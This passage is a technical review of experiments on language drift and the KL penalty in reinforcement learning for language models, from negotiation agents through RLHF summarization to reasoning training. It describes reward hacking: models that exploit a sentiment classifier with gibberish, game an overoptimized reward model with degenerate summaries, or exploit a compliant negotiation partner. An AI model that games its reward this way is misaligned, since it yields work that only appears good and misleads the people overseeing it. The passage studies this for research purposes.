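In conversation, a model's reward also depends on its partner. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people had to divide books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, totaling 10, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a network to imitate these conversations and then used REINFORCE to raise its score in negotiations with a copy of itself.

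"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" reports that the agents diverged from human language when both copies of the model were updated. The paper gives no measurements of the drift, so this well-known result rests on one sentence. A plausible explanation is that two agents that learn together can give words any meaning, as long as both use the same meanings, because the reward depends on the deal and not on the English.

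Lewis and colleagues added two safeguards. They froze the partner, which responded best to human-like messages because it had learned only from people. They also made one supervised update on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates, which has much the same effect as a mixed loss. Still, the perplexity of human messages under the trained model rose from 5.47 to 5.86, an increase of about 0.07 nats per token. They noted that this might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse language.

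With these safeguards, the agent's average score against the frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1. But its average score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations that ended in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. The agent had apparently learned to exploit a partner that gave in more easily than people do. Keeping its language close to human language did not prevent this, because the messages could still be good English.

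Later researchers called the problem language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents that train only to complete a task. In their remedy, a copy of the model, the teacher, trains on the task for a while, and the original model then learns to imitate the teacher's output. This cycle repeats with a new teacher each time, using no human text during training and no explicit penalty. In their tests, the method reduced drift and improved task performance over the baselines.

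*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) compared several constraints in a game where agents communicate by translating. Training on reward alone made the distribution of words flatter than in natural language and produced a lot of repetition. Adding a reward for text that is likely under a language model made the distribution much sharper than in natural language, with common grammatical words far too frequent. One would expect this without an entropy term to balance the reward. The agents kept the grammar and intended meaning best when the training also tied their messages to images.

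Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, built the safeguard into the network's structure. One part chooses a code that stands for what to say, and another part, trained on human conversations, turns the code into words. Reinforcement learning changes only the first part, so the reward can affect which messages the model chooses but not how it words them. They report that this method avoided incomprehensible text and found diverse strategies in the negotiation game.

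Zhao and colleagues proposed reporting such experiments with a curve instead of a single final score. At each checkpoint during training, they record the task reward and the perplexity of human conversations under the model. For each perplexity level, they plot the highest reward among checkpoints at or below that level. The curve reveals when a model earns its reward by abandoning English, which a final score can hide. It does not measure variety, which they assessed separately in the negotiation game. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used a modified version of that game and found that self-play made the dialogues less diverse.

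## Experiments that vary the KL penalty in training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces overlap metrics such as ROUGE with a reward model trained on human preferences. It also starts from a large pretrained language model, π0, that is worth staying close to. The most direct tests of what the KL penalty does are experiments in which researchers varied its weight or removed it. The researchers measured the quality of the outputs much more carefully than their variety.

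### GPT-2 without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues intended the KL penalty to preserve entropy, keep the reward valid and keep the text coherent. They first tested their method on a known reward, training GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. The reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews.

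With the KL penalty, the continuations were ordinary sentences in a cheerful tone. Without it, the model wrote "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The paper lists two continuations for each of three unrelated passages, and all six are this string. The average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability from the classifier that the text was positive. A run with an entropy bonus instead of the penalty reached the same score and also produced gibberish.

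The run without the penalty therefore shows both collapse and degeneration. The classifier was trained only on product reviews, so its scores were unreliable for strings that no reviewer would write.

A rough calculation shows why even a light penalty would rule this string out. Suppose π0 gives the string a probability of e^−150 (an invented figure), and the string scores 8 points more than an ordinary continuation. A model that always wrote it would have a KL of 150 nats from π0, so at any β above 0.053 its reward after the penalty would be lower than π0's.

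Training on the same classifier produced readable text with the KL penalty and gibberish without it. The earlier summarization experiments could not show this effect for a KL penalty. But readable text isn't necessarily what people want. Labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the penalized classifier-trained model in 77% of cases. The penalty kept both models fluent, but the model trained on human comparisons was more useful because its reward was better.

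### Holding the KL at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from π0. The penalized objective has a single optimum, so runs that share a reward and β but end at different distances cannot all have reached it.

To make runs comparable, they sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the KL near a chosen target:

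e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e).

β rises if the model has moved too far and falls if it has stayed too close. Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. For the tasks with human labelers, the target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description.

In the Bayesian reading, a fixed β sets the strength of the evidence in advance. The controller instead fixes how far the posterior may lie from the prior, and this distance determines the strength of the evidence. The trainer no longer chooses β directly but still has to choose the distance, which cannot be derived from Bayes' rule.

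Using a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL and compared it with the best reward possible at each KL. They estimated the best reward by sampling many continuations from π0 and weighting each by exp(r/β), which approximates the posterior. After 2 million training continuations, the number they used in their main experiments, the trained models fell well short of the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap.

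This supports the Bayesian account of the optimum that penalized training approaches, and shows that runs of ordinary length can stop well before reaching it. At larger distances from π0, the reward kept rising and the text became less natural, but the researchers could no longer estimate the optimum, because sampling from π0 seldom finds the texts that make up most of the posterior. At 10 nats, those texts are roughly 22,000 times rarer under π0 than under the posterior.

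### The choice of reference model

In these experiments, π0 was a modified version of GPT-2. For the passages from novels, Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books. For all tasks, they also sharpened its predictions by lowering the temperature, a setting that raises the odds between tokens to a power. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with a probability of 0.9 against a single alternative rises to about 0.96. Training started from the sharpened model and the KL penalty was measured against it, so the penalty did not pull the trained model back toward the rare tokens that can derail raw GPT-2 samples.

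In summarization, the choice of reference model greatly affected how much the trained models copied. When Ziegler and colleagues trained directly from pretrained GPT-2, the models copied 71% of their sentences whole when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% when summarizing news articles. When they started from a version already trained on human-written summaries, the figures fell to 6% and 30%.

Labelers preferred the copying models to the ones that started from human summaries in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, against 11 of 30 from the model that started from human summaries. They suspected that labelers working quickly looked for copying because it is easy to see.

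The KL penalty did not prevent this narrowing. The narrowing probably adds few nats to the KL divergence, because a language model that has started to repeat a sentence from its prompt gives the rest of that sentence a high probability. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, silence added little KL divergence for the same reason.

### The flipped sign

Ziegler and colleagues also report that they introduced a bug while reorganizing their code. It flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored what labelers disliked. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model "optimized for negative sentiment while still regularizing towards natural language".

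The labelers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism that would let any labeler stop a training run.

Their one-paragraph explanation is incomplete. Reversing both signs in the formula r(x) − β·ln(π(x)/π0(x)) would reward the model for moving away from π0, which should have made the text less natural. They say that the penalty still favored natural language but do not describe how the code did this.

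The run produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output", which shows that a model can remain fluent while training pushes it toward the text its labelers would rate worst. A KL penalty can preserve the language of π0, but it does not ensure that the reward favors good text. The model also narrowed to one kind of content, although the paper gives no measurements or samples from this run.

### Summaries at 250 nats

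Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The KL penalty discouraged divergence from a model already trained on human-written summaries. Their main runs used a penalty coefficient β of 0.05, and labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

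The difference between two summaries' rewards is the predicted log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other, so a difference of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to 1. At β = 1, the posterior would multiply the better summary's relative probability by 1.6. At β = 0.05, it multiplies it by exp(10), or about 22,000, as if 20 independent judges had each given the same odds. The setting that worked, β = 0.05, therefore treats the reward as much stronger evidence than the predicted odds imply.

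Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize against a reward model. They used PPO to train models with different values of the KL coefficient β against an earlier version of their reward model, and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

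The most extreme samples came from a model with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model, or more than 5 nats per token. One begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The researchers call these summaries long, low in quality and "full of idiosyncrasies", but note that they still give the rough gist of each post.

The damage is easy to miss with some of the usual measures. Eight summaries of unrelated posts all contain three question marks followed by "negatively effecting", and most go on to demand a change to somebody's "dumbass" behavior. Because the model had settled on a template and filled in the details from each post, a count of identical outputs would show no collapse, even though Self-BLEU would show a great deal.

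Stiennon and colleagues also wanted the penalty to prevent collapse and to keep outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training. Their experiment tests the second purpose much better than the first. In the final human evaluations, every model picked its most probable token at each step, because this gave better summaries than random sampling, so a model that had collapsed onto one good summary per post would have scored as well as one that could still write many.

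They also checked whether the supervised model's probability for a summary predicted which summaries people preferred. On pairs of summaries from models trained with human feedback, it agreed with labelers at most half the time, no better than guessing, while their reward models agreed 62% of the time. The supervised model's probabilities therefore give little information about which of two readable summaries is better. They are useful because they make the KL penalty large for text like the landlord summary.

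### Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then trained language models to maximize a proxy's score while recording the gold score.

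They set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those designed to test it. In these runs, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d·(a − b·ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero, the starting model's score, at ln d = a/b. The second distance is e times the first, so the KL there is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak, whatever the constants are. A run that goes too far can therefore lose everything it gained, although the fitted curve is unreliable very close to the start.

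Gao and colleagues then varied the penalty, using a language model and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but the score at any given distance from the starting model stayed the same. They compare the effect to ending training early, and warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but their gold score was not measurably higher, so the gap between proxy and gold was larger. The higher proxy score is what one would expect if the penalty brings the model closer to the posterior, because the posterior has the highest possible proxy reward at its distance from π0.

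That is a problem for the claim that the Bayesian posterior is the right target, at least when the reward is a flawed proxy. The posterior gets the highest proxy reward possible within a limited distance from π0, even where that means exploiting the proxy's mistakes. It is still a good target for someone who trusts the reward, and it becomes a better one as the reward becomes more reliable.

Gao and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty against proxy reward models that ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on different amounts of data. Larger proxies and more data generally gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. In these experiments, changing the proxy changed the gold score reached at a given KL distance, while changing the penalty only changed the distance at which a run ended up.

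### Why early stopping can imitate a penalty

A simple case shows why ending a run early could do the same job as a KL penalty. Suppose each text has its own adjustable score, and every update raises that score by η·(r(x) − E[r]), where η is a small step size. The E[r] part is the same for all texts and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. After t updates,

π(x) is proportional to π0(x)·exp(η·t·r(x)).

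This is exactly the posterior for β = 1/(η·t). With η = 0.1, stopping after 10 updates gives the posterior for β = 1, and stopping after 100 gives the posterior for β = 0.1. The training uses no penalty, but the result still depends on π0 because training started there.

Plain policy gradient does not follow this rule exactly, since it updates common texts faster than rare ones. In the earlier toy case, where text A fails and texts B and C both pass, the comparison with the posterior at the same reward looks like this:

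| Share of outputs that pass | Odds of B to C, plain policy gradient | Odds of B to C, posterior | KL, plain policy gradient | KL, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 14.2 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 1.14 |

Early on, the two are almost indistinguishable. By the time nearly all outputs pass, the unpenalized run has lost much of its variety.

The difference would not show in a quality score, because B and C are equally good and the reward is the same in both cases. The result of Gao and colleagues is therefore compatible with the idea that a penalty protects diversity, since they measured proxy and gold scores, which don't measure whether a model gives one good answer or many. Their finding weakens the case for the penalty as a way to improve quality but leaves largely untested whether it preserves variety.

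Gao and colleagues connect their results to the Bayesian account. They note that Korbak and colleagues analyzed runs with different KL penalties, while their own runs had no penalty and differed in KL distance, but they treat varying the penalty and varying the distance as equivalent in their setting. They also found that a 6-billion-parameter language model over-optimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. They suggest this may be because a larger model is simply a more accurate prior over human-written answers.

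### Training without a penalty but with restraint

The reader who argued that well-tuned PPO does not need the penalty was referring to runs that change the model only a little. For such runs, the reader expected any method to work if it raises the reward reasonably well and controls how much the model changes. The reader added that much heavier optimization might bring back the familiar problem of too little exploration.

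Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of the KL from the starting model if PPO is well tuned. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they say they do not know why.

Without a KL penalty, the KL from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, even though each update was small. At that rate, a run that has moved 1 nat after 100 steps will have moved 100 nats after 1,000. This growth suggests that successive updates push in much the same direction, since updates in random directions would partly cancel out.

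The gibberish from Ziegler and colleagues fits this. They also trained with PPO, and its limit on each update did not keep GPT-2's output readable without the KL penalty. Their run may have lasted too long or used settings suited to a penalized run. PPO alone is therefore not enough to keep the output readable, and the comment is right only with its qualifications about tuning and small changes.

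It helps to separate the different kinds of restraint, because a run with β = 0 can still have several of them.

| Restraint | What it limits | If training continues |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty toward π0 | Total distance from π0 | The model settles at a distance that depends on β and the reward |
| PPO's limit on each update | Distance per update | The model keeps drifting |
| Early stopping | Number of updates | Training has ended |
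| Best-of-n sampling | The gain in any text's probability, at most n times | More samples allow only slow further movement |

Best-of-n sampling, the last row, does not train the language model. It draws n answers from π0 and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL from π0 is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. A string with probability e^−150 under π0 would remain practically impossible.

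Best-of-n can still over-optimize. Its gold score followed a curve of the form d·(a − b·d), which also rises and then falls. Answers drawn from π0 and selected by a flawed score can therefore get worse while remaining the sort of text that π0 writes. The heavy-tailed reward result also implies that over-optimization can happen well before text stops being fluent.

Gao and colleagues found that, for the same amount of optimization, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from π0 in KL than best-of-n did, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. They also note that a model can move far from π0 without affecting the proxy or gold score, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning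 reached a higher peak.

New human labels can replace another part of what the penalty does. A reward model becomes unreliable when the trained model writes text unlike anything the labelers have seen, and labels on the new text make it reliable on a wider range of text. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during each such run, and on both summarization tasks labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained with a fixed reward.

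Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit of splitting a run into k rounds with a new reward model each time. If the distances d add up across rounds, the final gold score rises by b·d·ln k, and its peak lies k times further away in d, or k² times in KL. Four rounds would allow 16 times the KL before the gold score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

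Fresh labels do nothing directly for variety, however, because the optimum of reward alone in each round is still the single best text.

### Ablations from 2025

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the subject, still presents the KL penalty as the typical method in training on human preferences, and justifies it by the risk that the model will exploit errors in the reward model. According to the text, the reference model has often already had supervised training, as in the work of Stiennon and colleagues.

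*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares PPO with a method that retrains the reward model as the language model changes. Tuning the KL penalty coefficient β raised PPO's gold score, but the retraining method still had a higher best score and a higher score at a given KL.

The gain from tuning β can be reconciled with Gao and colleagues' results if a penalty works like early stopping. The right β would then leave a run near the peak of the gold score instead of beyond it, improving the final score without moving the gold-score curve. Retraining the reward model helps by shifting the curve itself, which also agrees with the earlier finding that a better reward helps where a penalty does not.

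The same study examined penalizing each round's KL from the previous round's model instead of the first model, which weakens the restraint. If each of five rounds moves the model 4 nats from the previous one, each covers a distance of √4 = 2 in d. If those distances add up, the total is 10, or a KL of 100 nats from the first model. A penalty relative to a recent model behaves more like PPO's limit on each update than like a prior, because the reference moves with the model.

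Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, ran some experiments without a KL penalty and others with a strong one. In those without a penalty, a small version of GPT-2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The outputs were short enough for the researchers to calculate the total probability of swear words exactly.

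Standard methods, including PPO, quickly lowered the probability of the bad words but then made little further progress, because the model rarely sampled them. Even at β = 0, reward training slowed long before it reached the optimum, where the bad words would have zero probability. Two-token outputs are too short to show repetition or broken sentences, so this experiment is not evidence that training without a penalty keeps text fluent.

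Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty when they trained a model with 1 billion parameters to produce longer outputs, of up to 100 tokens. The penalty's weight was 0.2 in one setting, where rewards ranged from about −7 to 7, and 2 in the other, where they ranged from about −10 to 10. At a weight of 2, even an increase from the lowest reward to the highest would offset a KL divergence of only about 10 nats.

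They chose such strong penalties so that runs would nearly converge with the computing power they had. With weaker penalties, runs took longer to converge, and extra training made more difference. Gao and colleagues likewise saw that the penalty determines how soon a run levels off. Comparing a penalized run with an unpenalized one after the same number of steps can therefore mislead, because the first may have nearly finished changing while the second is still moving away from π0.

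## Experiments in training for reasoning without a KL penalty

Since early 2025, many developers have trained language models on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where a program can check the final answer and assign a reward. Many of these recipes set the KL coefficient β to zero, so the objective does not depend on the pretrained model. The models still write readable solutions and score well on tests, which is the main evidence against the claim that removing the KL penalty ruins a model. However, the usual tests do not measure whether the models' outputs stay varied.

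### Recipes that leave the penalty out

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, ran the most direct comparison. They applied PPO to the base versions of Qwen2.5, which are open models that have been pretrained but not trained on instructions. They trained on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

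Hu and colleagues compared training a 7-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty to versions that added a KL term to the training loss, the reward, or both. The version without any KL term had the best average score on MATH500 (competition problems), AIME 2024 (a contest for American high school students) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Its responses also grew longer. They also report that both KL terms slowed training, so part of the gap may exist because those runs had not converged. Leaving out the KL loss also worked better in a second comparison, on a Llama model that had already had supervised training.

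Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 74.4%, up from the base model's 55.1%, although it had trained only on mathematics and reasoning. This gain is evidence that the model had not lost its command of language. Hu and colleagues judged its text by length, format and how often it contained words such as "wait" and "recheck", but did not measure how much repeated answers to the same problem differed.

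Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left out the KL penalty in *DAPO* but did not test the effect of removing it. They reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so a penalty for doing so is unnecessary. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 17,000 mathematics problems, rewritten so that every answer was an integer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their baseline was GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. It reached 30% on AIME 2024, and four changes to the algorithm and reward raised this to 50%. Removing the KL penalty was not one of those changes, so the 20-point gain does not measure its effect.

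Early runs by Yu and colleagues collapsed. Entropy fell quickly, and some groups of responses to the same prompt were nearly identical. Yu and colleagues started from a GRPO objective that includes a KL term, but they do not make clear whether these runs used it, so the collapse is weak evidence for or against the penalty.

Yu and colleagues also found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response, and the degenerate text in long responses was corrected only weakly. They gave every token equal weight and subtracted from the reward a length penalty that grew from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. Both changes targeted the degeneration without using π0.

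Other developers disagreed on whether to use a KL loss. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the recipes that omit it, and Mistral's Magistral omits it too. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the loss and also reported substantial improvements. The survey also describes a comparison in which Skywork-OR1's developers added a KL loss when training a 7-billion-parameter model. The divergence from the reference model fell quickly toward zero, accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving, and they left the loss out of their final recipe.

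### A small penalty over a long run

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Up RL*, where they trained for much longer. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write chains of reasoning by imitating DeepSeek's larger model (distillation). They trained it in eight successive runs, using about 16,000 GPU hours, on mathematics, coding, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following tasks that a program can check.

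Liu and colleagues found that with GRPO and no KL penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced this collapse, as did the wider clipping range from *DAPO* and an entropy bonus applied only when entropy fell below a target. They used the penalty and the wider clipping range together, and left out the entropy bonus because it needed more careful tuning. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, but found that a higher temperature only delayed the decline.

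If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and β is 0.0001, turning a wrong response into a right one offsets the penalty on 10,000 nats of divergence. That is more than one nat for every token under the limit of about 8,000 tokens that applied during most of the training. (GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the exact tradeoff varies.) Such a penalty can hardly stop the model from leaving π0 to get an answer right. It can still affect the choice among equally correct answers, which the reward does not distinguish, because shifts in log-probability add up over thousands of tokens. A drift of 0.1 nats per token over 8,000 tokens adds a penalty of 0.08.

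Liu and colleagues suggest that the case against the penalty applies mostly to base models, which have to change a great deal before they can reason, whereas their model could reason from the start. The evidence for this is mixed. Skywork's developers also started from a distilled model and found that a KL loss stalled it, and one of the comparisons by Hu and colleagues used a model with earlier supervised training. Skywork's divergence fell to nearly zero, as it would under a strong penalty, so the disagreement may be due to the size of β.

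| Comparison | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Higher accuracy and longer responses without KL terms |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, after supervised training | Most stable without a KL loss |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7B, distilled | Accuracy stalled with a KL loss |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5B, distilled | Entropy held up better at β = 0.0001 than at 0 |

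The penalty also caused a problem over long training, because the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank as the model moved away from its reference. Liu and colleagues addressed this with a reference reset, in which they paused training, replaced the reference model with a copy of the current model, cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients, and resumed. The penalty then restarted from zero and applied only to further movement.

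In Bayesian terms, a reset makes the old posterior the new prior. This is normally done when new evidence arrives, but here much of the evidence is the same reward counted again. If each stage reached its optimum, the model's distribution after two stages would be proportional to π0(x)·exp(2r(x)/β), which is the posterior from a single stage with half the β. With a yes/no reward and a β this small, the second stage would change little, because the first would already have removed nearly all the wrong answers.

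In practice, training stages stop before reaching the optimum, and a reset then makes their accidental shifts in probability permanent. In the earlier toy case, plain policy gradient raised the odds between two equally good texts from 2 to 14.2. A penalty toward π0 would pull the odds back toward 2, but after a reset it would pull them toward 14.2 instead.

The resets seemed to help training recover. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, its score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored it. They cannot tell how much of the recovery came from the new reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer state, and later stages changed the data, the reward or the number of samples. By the end, the model had improved by about 15% on mathematics, 14% on coding and 55% on logic puzzles.

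The penalty did not prevent degeneration either. During the third run, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and did not stop. The researchers fixed this by lowering the reward for responses that did not end properly, much as Yu and colleagues had done for overlong ones.

### How far the model drifts

How much a KL penalty could add depends on how far training moves a model without one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this in *RL's Razor*, using GRPO with a yes/no reward and no KL term. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. For each task they also trained models by supervised learning on example answers, and they compared dozens of models with different settings.

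The two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, but supervised training lowered scores on unrelated tests of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming, most steeply after the mathematics task. Reinforcement learning left those scores nearly unchanged, and its models also stayed much closer to π0 in KL divergence on the new task.

The KL divergence between the trained model π and the pretrained model π0 predicted how much the trained model forgot. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on KL(π0, π) alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. KL(π0, π) averages over what the pretrained model would write, so it rises steeply when a model stops producing text that π0 used to produce. The other direction, which the KL penalty uses, accounted for almost as much of the variation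 in the image experiment, 93%.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, which were already fairly likely under π0, while supervised training uses text from another source. To check this, they trained a model only on its own correct responses, without penalizing the incorrect ones, and it behaved like GRPO. A method that used negative examples from another model behaved like supervised training.

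They also prove a lemma that gives the shortest possible route to a perfect score. Among all distributions that give only right answers, the one closest to π0 is π0 with its wrong answers filtered out. Its KL from π0 is −ln Z, where Z is the share of π0's own answers that are right:

| Share of π0's answers that are right | Smallest KL for a model that is always right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 nats |
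| 1% | 4.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats |

These distances are short compared with the 250 nats between the summarizer that wrote the landlord post and its reference. If π0 already solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a model can in principle solve it every time while its text remains almost the same, token for token.

They further claim, in a theorem, that policy gradient converges to this closest solution under suitable conditions, but ordinary gradient steps do not. In the toy case with three texts, training ends with all the probability on text B, 1.61 nats from π0, while the filtered mixture of B and C is only 1.20 nats away. The theorem would hold for a procedure that filtered the model's samples and fully refitted the model to them in each round, because the odds between B and C would then never change.

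Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar result with images. They asked a network whether a handwritten digit was even or odd and accepted any digit of the right kind, so many answers were equally correct. They then calculated the accepted answers closest to the original network's and used supervised learning to train a model on them. This model forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without a penalty therefore stays closer to π0 than ordinary supervised training does, but not as close as it could. None of their models had an explicit KL penalty, so the study did not test the effect of adding one.

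### Training on coin flips

If a pretrained model already has most of the abilities that reasoning training brings out, it might improve even when the reward is useless. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, and ran 500 updates on generated arithmetic word problems.

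The effect of the rewards depended on the checkpoint. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, when the model solved 2.5% of the problems, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points and random rewards by 4.3. The next stage of OLMo-2's training, mid-training, used a smaller set of selected material that included similar problems. From a checkpoint early in that stage, where accuracy was 13.5%, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, because four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

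Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. The highest scores also come from checking the answers of several runs and picking the best one, and the training itself did not have that feedback.

Mao and colleagues then looked for what made the gains possible. They trained two checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more. In another test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, some runs rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompt determined which of the model's existing abilities the training brought out.

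Rewards assigned by coin flip can change a model because their effects do not cancel out in any one run. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so a constant reward would have no effect, although it was enough to narrow the output distributions of Choshen and colleagues' translation models. Random rewards leave some responses above the average and some below. Mao and colleagues prove that the resulting policy gradient is zero on average but varies around zero by an amount that depends on the model and the prompt.

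Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and a coin flip decides whether the word it picks becomes more or less likely. The log odds between the words go up as often as down, but the steps shrink as the model becomes more certain, because it then nearly always picks the likelier word, and updates on that word change the odds little. After many updates, the model will usually be close to certain about one of the words, so even an uninformative reward can narrow a model in the long run.

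The experiment comes close to a test of β = 0, but while the runs with correct rewards had no term meant to hold the model near π0, the random-reward runs included one with a weight of 0.01. Mao and colleagues point out that this term does not work as a KL penalty. It adds ln π(x) − ln π0(x) to the loss for each sampled text, and the second part is a constant, so π0 has no influence on the update. The formula that Liu and colleagues used avoids this problem because it lowers a sampled token's probability only if the model now gives it more than the reference does. Neither kind of run therefore had an effective penalty toward π0, and the pretrained model served only as a starting point.

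### Why the text stays readable

The reward partly explains why training for reasoning can avoid degeneration without a KL penalty. The classifier that Ziegler and colleagues used rated one string of gibberish as almost certainly positive. A program that compares an integer with the correct one is much harder to exploit. A model that writes nonsense and guesses at an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, will be right about once in a thousand attempts. Text that consistently leads to the right answer has to contain some working, and the easiest kind for the model to learn is the kind it saw in pretraining.

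The check protects only text that affects the answer, because it covers only the last line. In both recipes with reported degeneration, the problem appeared in the unchecked text. Yu and colleagues found gibberish in overlong responses, and the model trained by Liu and colleagues repeated itself after answering. Both groups had to add a requirement to the reward to address this. Some released models mix languages or reason in text that people cannot follow, which a check on the final answer would not discourage either.

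The narrowing is also easy to overlook because it shows only in repeated samples from the same prompt. Hu and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question but reported only their average accuracy, which doesn't show whether the responses differed. Yu and colleagues noticed the collapse because they looked at groups of responses to the same prompt.

Starting from a pretrained model and limiting the number of updates probably matter most for fluency. The 32-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues had only 1,200 updates with a small learning rate, and the lemma from *RL's Razor* shows that a model can become accurate without moving far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues trained for longer than most and saw falling scores, sudden jumps in KL and runaway repetition, even with a small KL penalty. They did not run the full training without a penalty, so we can't tell from their experiment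 whether β = 0 would have ended in unreadable text.

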